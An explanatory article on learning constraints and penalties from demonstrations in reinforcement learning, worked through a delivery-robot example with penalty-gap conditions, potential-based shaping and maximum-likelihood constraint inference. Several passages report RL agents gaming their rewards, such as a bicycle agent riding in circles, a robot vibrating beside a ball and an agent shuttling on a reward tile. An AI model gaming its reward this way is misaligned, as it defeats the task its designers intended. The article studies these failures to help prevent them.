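# When penalties learned from demonstrations change the task an agent pursues

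## Task rewards, constraints and penalties learned from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. The designer writes the reward to describe a task, but usually leaves out most of the limits that a person doing the task would observe without thinking. One way to add those limits is to record someone who observes them, infer from the recordings what that person was avoiding, and subtract a matching penalty from the agent's reward. If the penalty is the wrong size or in the wrong place, the limit may have no effect, or the agent may stop pursuing the task altogether.

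Suppose a delivery robot has three options. A short route through a garden earns 10, a longer route by road earns 8, and staying at home earns 0. These numbers are the *task reward*, written r, which defines the job before anyone adds a penalty. The person who demonstrates the job always takes the long route because the garden is off limits. The task reward doesn't account for this rule, so a robot that maximises it goes through the garden. The table gives each option's score under different penalties that a learner might subtract after watching the demonstrations.

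| Penalty | Short route | Long route | Stay home | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0 | Short route |
| 1 on the garden | 9 | 8 | 0 | Short route |
| 3 on the garden | 7 | 8 | 0 | Long route |
| 3 on the garden, 9 on being outdoors | −2 | −1 | 0 | Stay home |

A penalty of 1 is too small to change what the robot does. With a penalty of 3, the robot does what the demonstrator does. In the last row, the learner also applies a penalty of 9, once per trip, for being outdoors at all. The road still scores above the garden, but both now score less than doing nothing, so the robot leaves the parcel at home. This is a *task change*, an unintended change in the optimal behaviour, beyond what the demonstrator's real limit requires. An exact condition, based on the differences between options, determines when a penalty keeps the intended option optimal.

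### States, policies and returns

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, this is where it is and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as turning in at the garden gate. The *dynamics* are the way states change in response to actions, and they include what the robot's body can do. A *policy* specifies an action for each state, or a probability for each action available there. "Always take the road" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the gate to decide whether to turn in. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions.

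The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 12 on delivery and loses 1 per step, with two steps through the garden and four by road. With γ = 1, the returns are the earlier 10 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the short route returns 8.9 and the long one about 5.3, because the road delays the reward by two steps. A penalty of 3 on the first step into the garden is no longer enough, because the short route still has the higher return, 5.9 against 5.3. A penalty that works under one discount factor may therefore fail under another. From here on, the robot's γ is 1.

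For a policy π, J(π, r) is the expected return in task reward r, and J(π, c) is the same quantity computed with a cost c in place of r.

### Constraints, penalties and the price λ

A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour that holds however large the task reward is. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the task reward, which a large enough reward can outweigh. With the original numbers, closing the garden has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for using it. But if roadworks reduce the reward for the long route from 8 to 6, a robot under the constraint still goes by road and earns 6, while a robot under the penalty goes through the garden because it earns 7 there even after the penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a similar two-path example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that a constraint rules out the forbidden state whatever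 the rewards and dynamics of a new environment, while a penalty might not keep the agent away from it.

Constraints can come from rules or from physical limits. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) describe a general-purpose model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may manage only 4 m/s². Both limits affect the driving that an observer records.

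The standard way to write a task with a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*, for which the usual reference is Altman's 1999 book of nearly that name. The agent solves

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d

where d is a budget for the expected cost. Let c be 1 for a trip through the garden and 0 otherwise. With d = 0 the robot may never enter, and the best it can do is 8. Liu and colleagues call this a hard constraint. With d = 0.25, a soft one, it may enter on one trip in four. The best policy uses the whole allowance and earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5 on average. The limit now applies to the average, but it is still a limit, since no reward, however large, buys a second garden trip in every four.

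That best policy has to randomise. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but some constrained problems do not.

Solvers commonly replace the budget with a price. They attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the cost and work with the *Lagrangian* form:

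minimise over λ, and maximise over π: J(π, r − λc) + λd

For a given λ, the agent faces an ordinary problem with reward r − λc. The garden is worth 10 − λ and the road 8, so the robot switches routes at λ = 2. At that value, the whole expression equals 8 + 2 × 0.25 = 8.5, the same as in the constrained problem. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the conditions under which the two agree in general. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). A budget of zero breaks the second condition whenever costs cannot be negative. In the robot's problem, any λ above 2 still selects the road even when the budget is zero.

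Policies with equal value can behave differently. At λ = 2 the two routes tie under r − 2c, so a robot maximising r − 2c could use the garden on any fraction of its trips, not only one in four.

The second and third rows of the table are the same sum with λ fixed at 1 and at 3. A fixed penalty differs from a constraint in who sets λ and when. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) treats the Lagrangian as a game between a policy and an adversary that adjusts λ according to how far the policy exceeds its limit. With a budget of zero and steps of 1, λ climbs from 0 to 1 to 2, where the routes tie. If the robot still uses the garden, λ rises to 3 and the robot takes the road. After the roadworks, the same procedure would raise λ past 4, while a penalty that someone fixed at 3 last month would stay at 3.

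### Demonstrations as evidence

*Demonstrations* are recorded behaviour of a person or agent who, the learner assumes, is doing the task within unstated limits. The robot's demonstrations are a log of trips, all by road. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from such behaviour, on the assumption that the demonstrator was maximising it. The log alone does not determine the reward function. A reward for using roads would explain the log, but so would a reward of zero for everything, because, as Scobee and Sastry note, every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero.

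*Constraint inference*, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, takes the task reward as known and infers only the limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction. Once r is known, the learner has to explain why the demonstrator gives up 2 points on every trip. Kim and colleagues start from the assumption that an action is probably forbidden if a reward-maximising policy would take it and the demonstrator does not. The *true constraint*, c*, is the limit the demonstrator obeyed, and the *inferred penalty*, ĉ, is what the learner concludes that limit to be. In the last row of the table, c* covers the garden, while ĉ covers both the garden and the street.

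Treating the reward as known is an assumption, though often a reasonable one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most reward functions combine "do this" with "do not do that", and that the first part is often easy to write. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still assume a known reward in their main setting. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls that assumption restrictive. Its method sorts demonstrators into groups and learns each group's reward, along with the constraints that all the groups share.

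Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so a learner needs a model of how closely behaviour tracks reward. The usual choice is the *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann-rational) demonstrator, whose probability of choosing a trajectory τ rises exponentially with its reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β × R(τ))

R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and β measures how well the demonstrator optimises. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), β = 0 describes a person who chooses at random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best options. If the garden were open, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 would take the short route 46% of the time, take the long one 37%, and stay home 17%. With β = 1, the demonstrator would take the short route 88% of the time and the long one 12%, and would almost never stay home. These odds depend only on the differences between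 rewards. Doubling every reward doubles those differences, which has the same effect as doubling β, so Scobee and Sastry can drop β from their notation and fold it into the reward.

A constraint gives forbidden trajectories probability zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Avoiding a trajectory is therefore evidence that it is forbidden, and the strength of that evidence depends on β. If the log holds ten trips, all by road, then with β = 1 it is about 1.7 billion times as probable if the garden is closed as it is if the garden is open. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 450. The ratio is larger when β is high because it is hard to explain why a careful optimiser would keep passing up 2 points without a constraint, while a low β means the demonstrator might have done so through carelessness.

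Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the exponential form. If all we assume about an agent is that its choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the most random distribution that fits is the Boltzmann one, with a lower β for a larger ε. In the open-garden example, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.24 points, and β = 0.1 to about 2.4. The paper also states explicitly that a demonstration under this model is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have performed. The learner never sees that set and can get it wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's comparisons between outputs, still calls the Boltzmann model the standard model of human decision-making and notes that the usual practice is to hold β fixed.

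### Why infer a limit instead of writing it down

The simplest reason to learn constraints from demonstrations is that people forget to state them. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking a friend in the kitchen to make toast. Nobody adds "and don't break the plates", and an owner instructing a household robot is likely to leave it out too. Even a constraint that someone remembers can be hard to express mathematically. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap between cars during a motorway merge, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather but must be larger when cars are moving fast on a wet road. A person who merges well may have no formula for the gap, but can supply recordings of their driving.

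Choosing the size of a penalty by hand is also difficult. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can't check before training which trade-off will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They conclude that safety requirements should be expressed as constraints, separate from the task reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) similarly argues that in safety-critical settings, learning an explicit unsafe region is more useful than learning a softened penalty.

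If the agent only had to repeat the demonstrated job, it could copy the demonstrator and avoid much of this machinery. Inferring the limit separately is meant to allow *transfer*, which is the use of a learned penalty or constraint with a different task, environment or agent. Ray and colleagues argue that a reward for assembling widgets may contain very little information about assembling anything else, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. In Lindner and colleagues' driving example, limits learned from drivers who turn left or right are applied to a car whose task is to go straight.

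Some experiments suggest that constraints learned from demonstrations can be reused. Anwar and colleagues learned a forbidden region from a simulated four-legged robot, then applied it to a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward and to the four-legged robot with two of its legs disabled. Both performed as well as an expert given the true constraint. *ILCL* (2025) trains policies in new environments with constraints learned elsewhere. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) tests a helper that watches a robot work with one partner, infers what the robot physically cannot do, and then has to work with the robot on a task the helper has never seen it attempt. But a 2025 review by Yue and colleagues found that most studies had applied their inferred constraints only in the environment where they had learned them.

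## How to tell whether an added penalty changes the task

A constraint is supposed to change behaviour, so it is not a fault that the delivery robot loses 2 points on every trip by following the garden rule. A robot that stays at home scores 10 points less than one that goes through the garden, but 2 of those points are lost to the rule itself and only the other 8 to a mistake in the penalty.

### Task loss and violation

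To keep the two apart, compare the agent with the best policy that obeys the true constraint, not with the best policy overall. Call that policy the *intended policy*, π*. *Task loss* is the task reward the agent gives up relative to it:

L(π) = J(π*, r) − J(π, r)

*Violation* is the amount by which the agent exceeds the true budget d:

V(π) = max(0, J(π, c*) − d)

For the robot, c* is 1 for a trip through the garden and d is zero.

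| Behaviour | Task reward | Task loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −2 | 1 |
| Long route | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A negative task loss always means that the agent broke the constraint, because no policy that obeys the constraint can earn more than π*. But an agent that breaks the constraint can still have a positive task loss if it does the job badly. For example, a robot that cuts through the garden and drops the parcel in a hedge, for a task reward of 3, has a task loss of 5 and a violation of 1. Both measures are needed, because ranking robots by task reward alone would put one that delivers through the garden first, and counting only violations would rate a robot that never leaves home the same as one that delivers by road.

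### The penalty-gap condition

Both measures need a finished policy. It is possible to work out in advance whether a penalty will leave π* optimal, using the differences between π* and its alternatives. For any other policy π, the *reward gap* is how much more task reward π collects, and the *penalty gap* is how much more penalty it collects:

reward gap = J(π, r) − J(π*, r)

penalty gap = J(π, ĉ) − J(π*, ĉ)

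The intended policy is optimal for the penalised reward r − ĉ if and only if, for every other policy, the penalty gap is at least the reward gap. Each gap is the other policy's expected total minus the intended policy's.

The proof takes one rearrangement. Returns are sums, so J(π, r − ĉ) = J(π, r) − J(π, ĉ). The intended policy is optimal exactly when

J(π*, r) − J(π*, ĉ) ≥ J(π, r) − J(π, ĉ) for every π

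Moving the penalties to one side and the task rewards to the other gives the condition, and these steps are reversible. If the difference in penalties equals the difference in task rewards, the policies tie and the agent may choose either.

Both gaps can be negative. Staying at home has a reward gap of −8, so the agent will prefer it only if it reduces the penalty by more than 8.

| Penalty | Short route (reward gap 2) | Stay home (reward gap −8) | Best option |
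|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the garden | Penalty gap 1, too small | Penalty gap 0, enough | Short route |
| 3 on the garden | Penalty gap 3, enough | Penalty gap 0, enough | Long route |
| 3 on the garden, 9 on being outdoors | Penalty gap 3, enough | Penalty gap −9, too small | Stay home |

The condition does not require ĉ to resemble c*. If the designer multiplies the penalty in the last row by 0.8, the three options score 0.4, 0.8 and 0, and the robot goes by road, even though the penalty still covers the whole street. Any multiplier between 2/3 and 8/9 works. If the charge for being outdoors were 15, no multiplier would work, because keeping the robot out of the garden takes a multiplier of at least 2/3, and getting it to leave home takes one of at most 8/15. Designers who add bonuses for exploration often shrink the multiplier until the bad behaviour stops. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and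 colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this is not guaranteed, in general, to preserve the optimal policies.

Checking every policy is impractical. A grid with 100 positions and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that never randomise, or about 10⁶⁰. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a version that one can check state by state. Let R be the reward the agent actually maximises, here r − ĉ. The intended actions are the optimal ones if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every action a,

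E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the intended actions and no others. Here s′ is the next state, and Ψ(s) turns out to be the best return available from s onwards. At the garden gate, with a penalty of 3, Ψ is 8. The road yields 8 and the garden 7, so the inequality holds. The grid needs 400 such checks. This is a stricter requirement than the gap condition, since it also covers states that the intended policy never reaches.

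### How the condition fails

A penalty on the intended behaviour reduces the penalty gap of every alternative. Taking the road earns the robot 8 more than staying at home, so it still makes the delivery when the penalty for being outdoors is up to 8. Above 8, it abandons the delivery, with a task loss of 8 and no violation.

Even an accurate penalty can change the task when the dynamics are noisy. Suppose the road runs beside the garden, the robot strays onto the grass on 5% of its road trips, and the owner tolerates that rate, so d = 0.05. With a penalty of 200 per visit to the grass, the average penalty for taking the road is 10, and the robot stays at home. Any penalty between about 2.1 and 160 keeps it on the road, so a larger penalty is not always safer.

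If the penalty on the forbidden behaviour is too small, the robot uses the garden and its task reward rises by 2. An engineer who watched only the task reward would mistake this for an improvement.

As with the roadworks, a penalty that suits one job can be too small for another. If an urgent parcel earns 20 through the garden and 12 by road, the reward gap is now 8, and a penalty of 3 no longer outweighs it. If the designer knows that the shortcut never gains more than 8, a penalty slightly above 8 is enough for every job, as long as it does not also lower the reward for the road too much. Without such a bound, a penalty's success in training is no evidence that it will work on a job with a larger gap.

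### Terms that never change the optimum

Some changes to the reward leave the optimal policies alone whatever the task is. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one, and adding the same total to every trajectory is another, although a constant added at every step has a different effect when episodes vary in length. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family. Assign any number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to each state, and add to the reward for each step

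F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The rewards r and r + F then have the same optimal policies. Adding such an F is called *potential-based reward shaping*. Designers use it to speed up learning when the task reward is rare, for instance by making the potential higher nearer the goal.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

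Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

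The potential must be zero in final states, a rule that is easy to forget. Suppose the potential is 12 at home and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1. If it is still 12 when an episode ends at home, staying there adds nothing to the score, while either delivery subtracts 12. The short route then scores −2, the long route −4 and staying at home 0, so the robot stays. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, all three options lose 12 and the short route remains the best. Forbes and colleagues credit this correction to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

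The potential does not have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) revises its potential throughout training, and the guarantee still holds. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), a potential-based term helps a kicking robot keep its balance. The other weights in the robot's reward trade stability against the quality of the kick, but the designers can give the potential-based term a large weight without changing which kick is best.

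*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also claims that any added term that is not a difference of potentials may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the undiscounted case, this is because two routes between some pair of states collect different totals from such a term. If one route collects 3 more, the term reverses the choice in an environment where the task reward favours the other route by 2. The claim concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so such a term may still be harmless in a particular one. For example, a penalty of 3 on the garden is not potential-based, but it produces the behaviour the owner wants.

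The best-known examples of harm come from bonuses for progress. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a simplified example. Each move has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit. If the bonus is instead a difference of potentials, the move back loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2 in total, as it would with no bonus.

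The football example has the same structure. Forbes and colleagues recount from Ng, Harada and Russell's paper that a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes this as toggling between touching the ball and not touching it. A potential of 1 for contact would have removed the gain from toggling, because breaking contact would have subtracted as much reward as making contact had added.

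Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran this comparison on agents that had to cross a small grid to a goal. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, and none learned the task. Using straight-line distance, they calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever was worth about 2.0 in discounted bonus. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

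### Why a potential cannot enforce a constraint

If the garden has a potential of −3 and every other place has a potential of 0, then with γ = 1 the robot loses 3 on entering the garden and gets 3 back on leaving. The short route therefore still scores 10. A potential-based term has a penalty gap of zero for every policy, but keeping the robot out of the garden requires a gap of at least 2.

A useful penalty must make the garden score lower than the road without making the road score lower than staying at home. A potential-based term can't put the garden below the road, and a term that can isn't guaranteed to work in every environment. So a designer who wants to enforce a limit has to give up the general guarantee and check the gaps in score between the options for the tasks the agent will actually face.

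Shaping can make forbidden behaviour more frequent while the agent is learning. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids contained lava, which ended the episode with no task reward. Their potential was negative everywhere except at final states, where it had to be zero, so stepping into lava earned a bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal received about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying never became optimal, because the shaping rewards still telescoped when summed, but this potential more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

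### Penalties that fit the same demonstrations

The gap condition also shows how little a learner can infer from a log of road trips. Suppose the learner considers penalties of g on the garden and o on being outdoors. The road is optimal whenever g is at least 2 and o is at most 8. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, all penalties in this range fit the log equally well, however many trips it contains. The table shows the effects of three of them on the original job, the urgent parcel, and a small parcel that earns 5 through the garden and 4 by road.

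| Penalty | Original job | Urgent parcel | Small parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on the garden | Road | Garden | Road |
| 30 on the garden | Road | Road | Road |
| 30 on the garden, 5 on being outdoors | Road | Road | Stay home |

The log determines the right choice only on jobs where the garden earns at most 2 more than the road and the road earns at least 8. On any other job, some penalty that fits the log gives the wrong choice. More trips help only if they are on other jobs. A demonstrator who takes the road with the urgent parcel shows that g is at least 8, and one who goes out with the small parcel shows that o is at most 4. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining demonstrations from several environments.

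Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the learner uses the penalty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a learner using inferred preferences to imitate someone doesn't need them to be the person's real preferences. Any penalty in the table works on the original task, but the ambiguity becomes a problem when the learner uses the penalty outside that task.

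Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which reward functions each kind of behavioural data cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. When the task reward r is known, any ambiguity about the total reward r − ĉ is ambiguity about the penalty ĉ. An optimal demonstrator's complete policy narrows the choice to reward functions with the same optimal actions in every state. Recorded trajectories narrow it less, because they contain only the states the demonstrator visited. In other states, the reward can take almost any value, as long as leaving the usual path stays unattractive. For example, a penalty of 13 for entering the garden combined with a bonus of 10 for crossing the lawn fits the robot's log as well as a single penalty of 3. If the next job starts inside the garden, the robot never incurs the penalty of 13 but still collects the bonus of 10 for crossing the lawn.

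A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more, because how often it makes mistakes depends on the size of the penalty. At the gate, the logarithm of the ratio of garden trips to road trips is β(2 − g). If the demonstrator uses the garden on 27% of trips and the road on 73%, the logarithm is about −1, so g is about 3 when β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 would infer a g of about 4 from the same trips.

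Skalse and colleagues prove that even with the right β and the complete policy, two kinds of ambiguity remain: potential-based shaping, and redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action in a way that keeps the average the same. Suppose the sprinklers in the garden run half the time. A penalty of 3 on every visit has the same average as a penalty of 6 when the sprinklers are on and 0 when they are off, so the two produce identical behaviour. In a garden whose sprinklers never run, the second penalty is always 0, so the robot walks in. More generally, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give any expected reward under the new dynamics. This theorem applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed among the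 action's possible results.

With the reward restricted in that way, the learner has to store γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as an average over next states, calculated with the old dynamics. Under new dynamics, that average is no longer a difference of potentials and can change the optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward of this kind generalises to new dynamics and new constraints only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant.

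Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider whether a learner could ignore the constraint and recover r − λc directly with standard inverse reinforcement learning. This is possible because a suitable bonus for randomising removes the ties between policies, so under Slater's condition the constrained problem has the same best policy as the unconstrained problem with reward r − λc. They warn that the recovered reward may fail under different dynamics or limits. It can also fail on a different job, as in the robot example. With a limit of one garden trip in four, the penalty weight λ rises from 2 on the original job to 8 for the urgent parcel. A robot that still maximises r − 2c will take every urgent parcel through the garden.

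## Inferring a penalty from demonstrations

Many penalties fit the same log of road trips, so a learner needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule, maximum likelihood, is to choose the constraint that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Scobee and Sastry turned this rule into an algorithm. Much of the later work is meant to correct its main fault, a tendency to forbid things only because the demonstrator happened not to do them.

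### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

The learner starts with the known task reward, a model of the environment without the unknown limits, and N demonstrations from a noisily rational demonstrator. With β folded into the reward, the probability of a trajectory τ under a set of constraints C is

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 if it does not

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that obeys C. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability of the whole log is the product of their separate probabilities:

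P(log | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

The numerator is the same for every C that the demonstrations obey, so the learner can make the log more probable only by reducing Z(C). This means forbidding trajectories with high rewards, which an unconstrained demonstrator would have taken most often. The constraint that makes the log most probable is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained behaviour without excluding any demonstration. If all the candidates were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the most probable constraint given the log.

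Comparing every possible set of constraints is impractical. A 9-by-9 grid has 81 cells, so there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of forbidden cells. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action or feature, such as being on grass.

1. Work out how a noisily rational agent would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the share of that agent's trajectories that would break it at least once.
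3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks, and pick the one with the largest share.
4. Measure how much closer the new constraint brings the predicted behaviour to the demonstrations. If the improvement is above a threshold, keep the constraint and go back to step 1. Otherwise, drop it and stop.

The standard calculation for step 2 counts visits, so a trajectory that enters a cell five times counts five times. Scobee and Sastry changed it to count each trajectory once, because a single visit is enough to break a constraint.

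Step 4 uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from an observed one and is zero when they match:

KL = Σ P_log(τ) × ln(P_log(τ) / P(τ | C))

The KL divergence is a better stopping rule than the probability of the log because it depends only on the proportions of different trajectories in the log. The log's probability falls with every extra demonstration, even if each one is as probable as the last.

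Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but only by a limited amount. After i rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ times as much probability as the best set of i constraints would. That is 75% for two constraints and at least 63% for any number. This guarantee covers how well the constraints fit the log, and constraints that fit well can still be wrong.

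For example, suppose the delivery robot has a fourth option, a canal towpath that it is allowed to use and that earns 7. With β = 1, an unconstrained demonstrator would take the garden on 84% of trips, the road on 11% and the towpath on 4%, and would almost never stay at home. The log again contains ten trips, all by road.

| Forbidden | Chance that a trip goes by road | Chance of ten road trips | KL divergence |
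|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% | 1 in 2.7 billion | 2.17 |
| Garden | 73.1% | 4.3% | 0.31 |
| Garden and towpath | 99.97% | 99.7% | 0.0003 |
| Everything except the road | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Forbidding the garden reduces the divergence by 1.86, so the learner keeps that constraint. Forbidding the towpath reduces it by another 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the learner correctly leaves the towpath open, but with a threshold of 0.1 it mistakenly forbids it.

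The length of the log also matters. A demonstrator who avoids only the garden has a 39% chance of taking the road three times in a row, a 4% chance of ten in a row, and a less than 0.01% chance of thirty in a row. All three logs have the same KL divergence, so they all fall on the same side of the threshold, although the shortest is very weak evidence that the demonstrator avoids the towpath.

### Tests on a grid and on people

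Scobee and Sastry found both effects in a simulation. An agent crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions, with a reward that favoured short paths. From 100 demonstrations and with a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints that agreed with the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was not evidence of a ban. Missing the ban did no harm on this task, but it could if the goal were up and to the left.

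They also measured the false-positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not real, and averaged it over ten sets of demonstrations. Lower thresholds raised the rate and more demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the constraints fitted the demonstrations very closely, but the false-positive rate was high. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the constraints are right.

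Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the task reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but marked only some of its squares, because marking those already made paths through the others unlikely. It also marked three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but could also have added more false constraints.

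The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single garden trip in the log would remove the garden from the list of candidates. Its probability formula is exact only when each action has one certain result. In these deterministic environments, if a constraint leaves a state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids the actions that lead there. An inferred constraint can therefore grow to include states that are not violations themselves but make one unavoidable.

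### Why the best fit forbids everything else

The last row of the robot's table has the highest possible likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything that does not appear in the demonstrations. More trips on the same job would not correct this if the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

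This answer does no harm on the original job, because the robot takes the road and earns 8. If a flood closes the road, the robot would take the towpath under the true constraint and earn 7, but the inferred constraint forbids every remaining option. If the designer puts a penalty of 30 on everything the demonstrator did not do, the garden scores −20, the towpath −23 and staying at home −30. The robot then goes through the garden and breaks the true constraint, because the penalty is the same for the garden and the towpath. If the designer exempts staying at home, the robot stays there, with a task loss of 7. Forbidding too much can therefore make an agent abandon its task or break the true constraint.

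### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Listing candidates works for a grid, but not for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network, ζ, that gives each action in each state a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the action is allowed, and a score near 0 means it is forbidden. The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. This score replaces the yes-or-no test of whether τ obeys C. Training alternates between two steps.

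In the policy step, the agent learns to maximise the task reward plus a bonus for randomness, while keeping the expected value of 1 − ζ(τ) below a small budget. The budget can't be zero because the network never outputs exactly 1, so no policy would qualify.

In the penalty step, the learner changes the network's weights in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the agent's trajectories

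This raises the scores of what the demonstrator did and lowers the scores of what the agent does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. A robot trained this way mostly goes through the garden at first, so the penalty step lowers the garden's score. The next policy mostly takes the road, but the bonus for randomness means it still uses the towpath on about 27% of trips. No demonstration includes the towpath, so its score falls too. The neural version tends to make the same error as the original.

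To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a *regulariser*, a term that makes forbidding things costly:

−δ × Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum runs over both the demonstrations and the agent's trajectories, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Lowering a trajectory's score improves the objective only if the gain in likelihood is greater than the extra amount this term subtracts. But the sum leaves out places that neither the demonstrator nor the agent has visited, and the likelihood term doesn't act on them directly, so their scores depend on how the network generalises.

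Training a new policy after every change to the network would be slow, so the method reuses trajectories from an older policy. It weights them to correct for the difference between that policy and the one the current network would produce, and trains a new policy once the difference grows too large. Anwar and colleagues found that both the weighting and the limit on this difference were important when they tried the method without them.

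In one test, an agent on a rectangular track earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it earned more than the demonstrator by driving back and forth on one tile. With a constraint learned from the demonstrator, who drove round the track, it did the same. The method also matched the demonstrator with two simulated robots that were not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. A rival method based on imitation learning did equally well in these tests.

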